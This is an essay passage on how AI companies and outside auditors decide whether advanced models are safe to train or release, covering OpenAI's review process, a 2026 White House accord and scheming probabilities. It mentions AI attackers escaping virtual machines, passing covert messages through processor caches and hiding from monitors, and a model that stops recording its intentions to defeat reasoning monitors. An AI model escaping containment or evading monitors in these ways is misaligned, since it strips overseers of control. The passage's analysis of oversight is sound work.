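Now that they can, a conference might receive far more papers than its reviewers could read carefully, some from authors who did not understand their own results. Suppose it responded by limiting each author to a few submissions, publishing every submission under its authors' names, and asking one author of each paper to explain the work in a recorded talk.

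Such rules would discourage careless submissions by requiring authors to spend time on an explanation and put their names to the result in public, but they would not make reviewers better at spotting mistakes. In the earlier formula, the conference would be trying to raise p, the share of good submissions, because it could not easily lower f, the reviewers' rate of false acceptances.

An automated alignment programme could not copy this approach directly, since its agents have no reputations to lose and can explain a thousand papers as easily as one. But the company that runs the agents could require a member of staff to understand and defend each result before anyone relied on it, as in the oral examinations that Bodkin and colleagues propose. The programme could then go only as fast as people can understand its results, and a company in a race might not accept that limit.

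### Who decides in practice

An AI company's own staff and leaders decide whether to go ahead with a model, and they may have days or weeks to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's current process. A model moves from research in closed environments to internal use by employees, and then to release. Before each move it must pass a safety review, which covers the safeguards as well as the model. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has also required safety cases and stronger evidence of alignment during training. The company says that these requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

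Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, from the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and had on many other occasions asked for more information before a final review.

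These reviewers can judge containment fairly well. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models attack its training environment, and includes the results in the safety cases used to decide whether training can proceed. The attackers have found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from a virtual machine (a simulated computer meant to isolate a program), and a way for agents to pass messages by altering data in a processor's cache. People can confirm each finding by reproducing it, and engineers can then fix it. OpenAI also reported that the attackers found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is weaker evidence, because it depends on how well the attackers searched. Since they are OpenAI's own models, they might miss a route that a differently trained model would find.

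Reviewers find it much harder to judge whether a model is aligned, and OpenAI recognises this. It says that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it depends heavily on security and on restricting what models can reach. This is sensible because reviewers can then ask whether a model could do harm under those restrictions, instead of whether it is inclined to, which nobody can reliably answer.

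OpenAI expects to rely more on alignment, and on controls built into the surrounding system, as models gain broader access. The reviewers who approve a release therefore have to rely most on evidence about alignment when the model can do the most damage. They may have learned a lot about the model by then, but mostly from its behaviour in closed environments that it could have recognised as closed.

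OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it does not depend on any single one. As with the ten studies, though, these layers may not be independent. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand times. If there is also a 2% chance of something that defeats all three at once, the figure rises to about 2%. One possible cause is a model that stops writing down its intentions, which would weaken both the monitors that read its reasoning during use and any earlier alignment tests that relied on that reasoning. Partly for this reason, OpenAI measures how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour, which would give it some chance of noticing the change.

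### Outside auditors

Outsiders are about to take a small part in these decisions. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, they committed to "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by each company's board. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and spoke approvingly of the companies policing themselves.

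The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed on deadlines with officials. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review whether it is keeping to the accord.

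An auditor can check many things that matter. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could check whether monitoring covers every training run that involves tools, as the company's rules require. OpenAI also expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and an auditor could use the records to see whether they did. An auditor could also compare a published safety report with the experiments behind it. These crisp tasks would catch a company that exaggerated its results or quietly skipped a step, and the prospect of an audit might deter some companies from trying.

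The accord focuses mainly on behaviour of this kind. The companies agreed to announce controls that monitor the alignment of models in critical areas, so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A model that enters a system without permission usually leaves a trace that an auditor can examine. But an auditor has no better way than the company's own researchers to tell whether the model would behave the same way with far more power. If experts disagree about what an experiment on a weak model shows about a stronger one, hiring one of them as an auditor does not resolve the disagreement.

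An outside auditor who doesn't share the company's assumptions could still improve an overall safety assessment. In the example of the ten studies, a shared assumption left a 17% chance of scheming, and dividing the studies between two unrelated assumptions reduced it to about 5%. An auditor who designed new tests around a different theory of how a scheming model behaves could have a similar effect. An auditor who only re-read the company's ten studies would confirm that the staff had run them properly, but would not reduce the 17%. Using another company's AI to check the work would also help, since copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

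This sort of independence needs time, money and access to the models, and each company will be choosing and presumably paying its own auditor. The auditors' authority is also uncertain. An auditor might conclude that the chance of scheming is 2%, but under the accord the company still decides whether that is low enough. A smaller difficulty is that the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so some may start work while the companies are still deciding what the audits should measure them against.
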